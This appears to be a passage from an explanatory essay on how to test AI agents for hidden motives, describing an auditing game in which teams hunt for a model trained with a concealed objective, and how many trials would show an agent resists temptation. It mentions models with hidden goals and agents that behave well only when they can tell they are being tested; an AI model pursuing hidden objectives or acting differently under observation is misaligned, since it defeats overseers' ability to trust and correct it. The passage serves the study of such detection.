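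The test would also have to catch bad agents. One group could secretly give some agents a flawed reward, and another could try to pick them out. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar exercise with a language model it had trained to have a hidden objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective. The team that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data. The model had stopped learning before the teams began, so the exercise didn't show whether they could detect a motive that changed as an agent learned.

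Good behaviour in a few tests would prove little. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 temptations, testers would need to see about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. That result would apply only to temptations like those tested, and only if the agent couldn't tell that it was being tested. Testers might need to start again if the agent had learned a great deal since its last trial.
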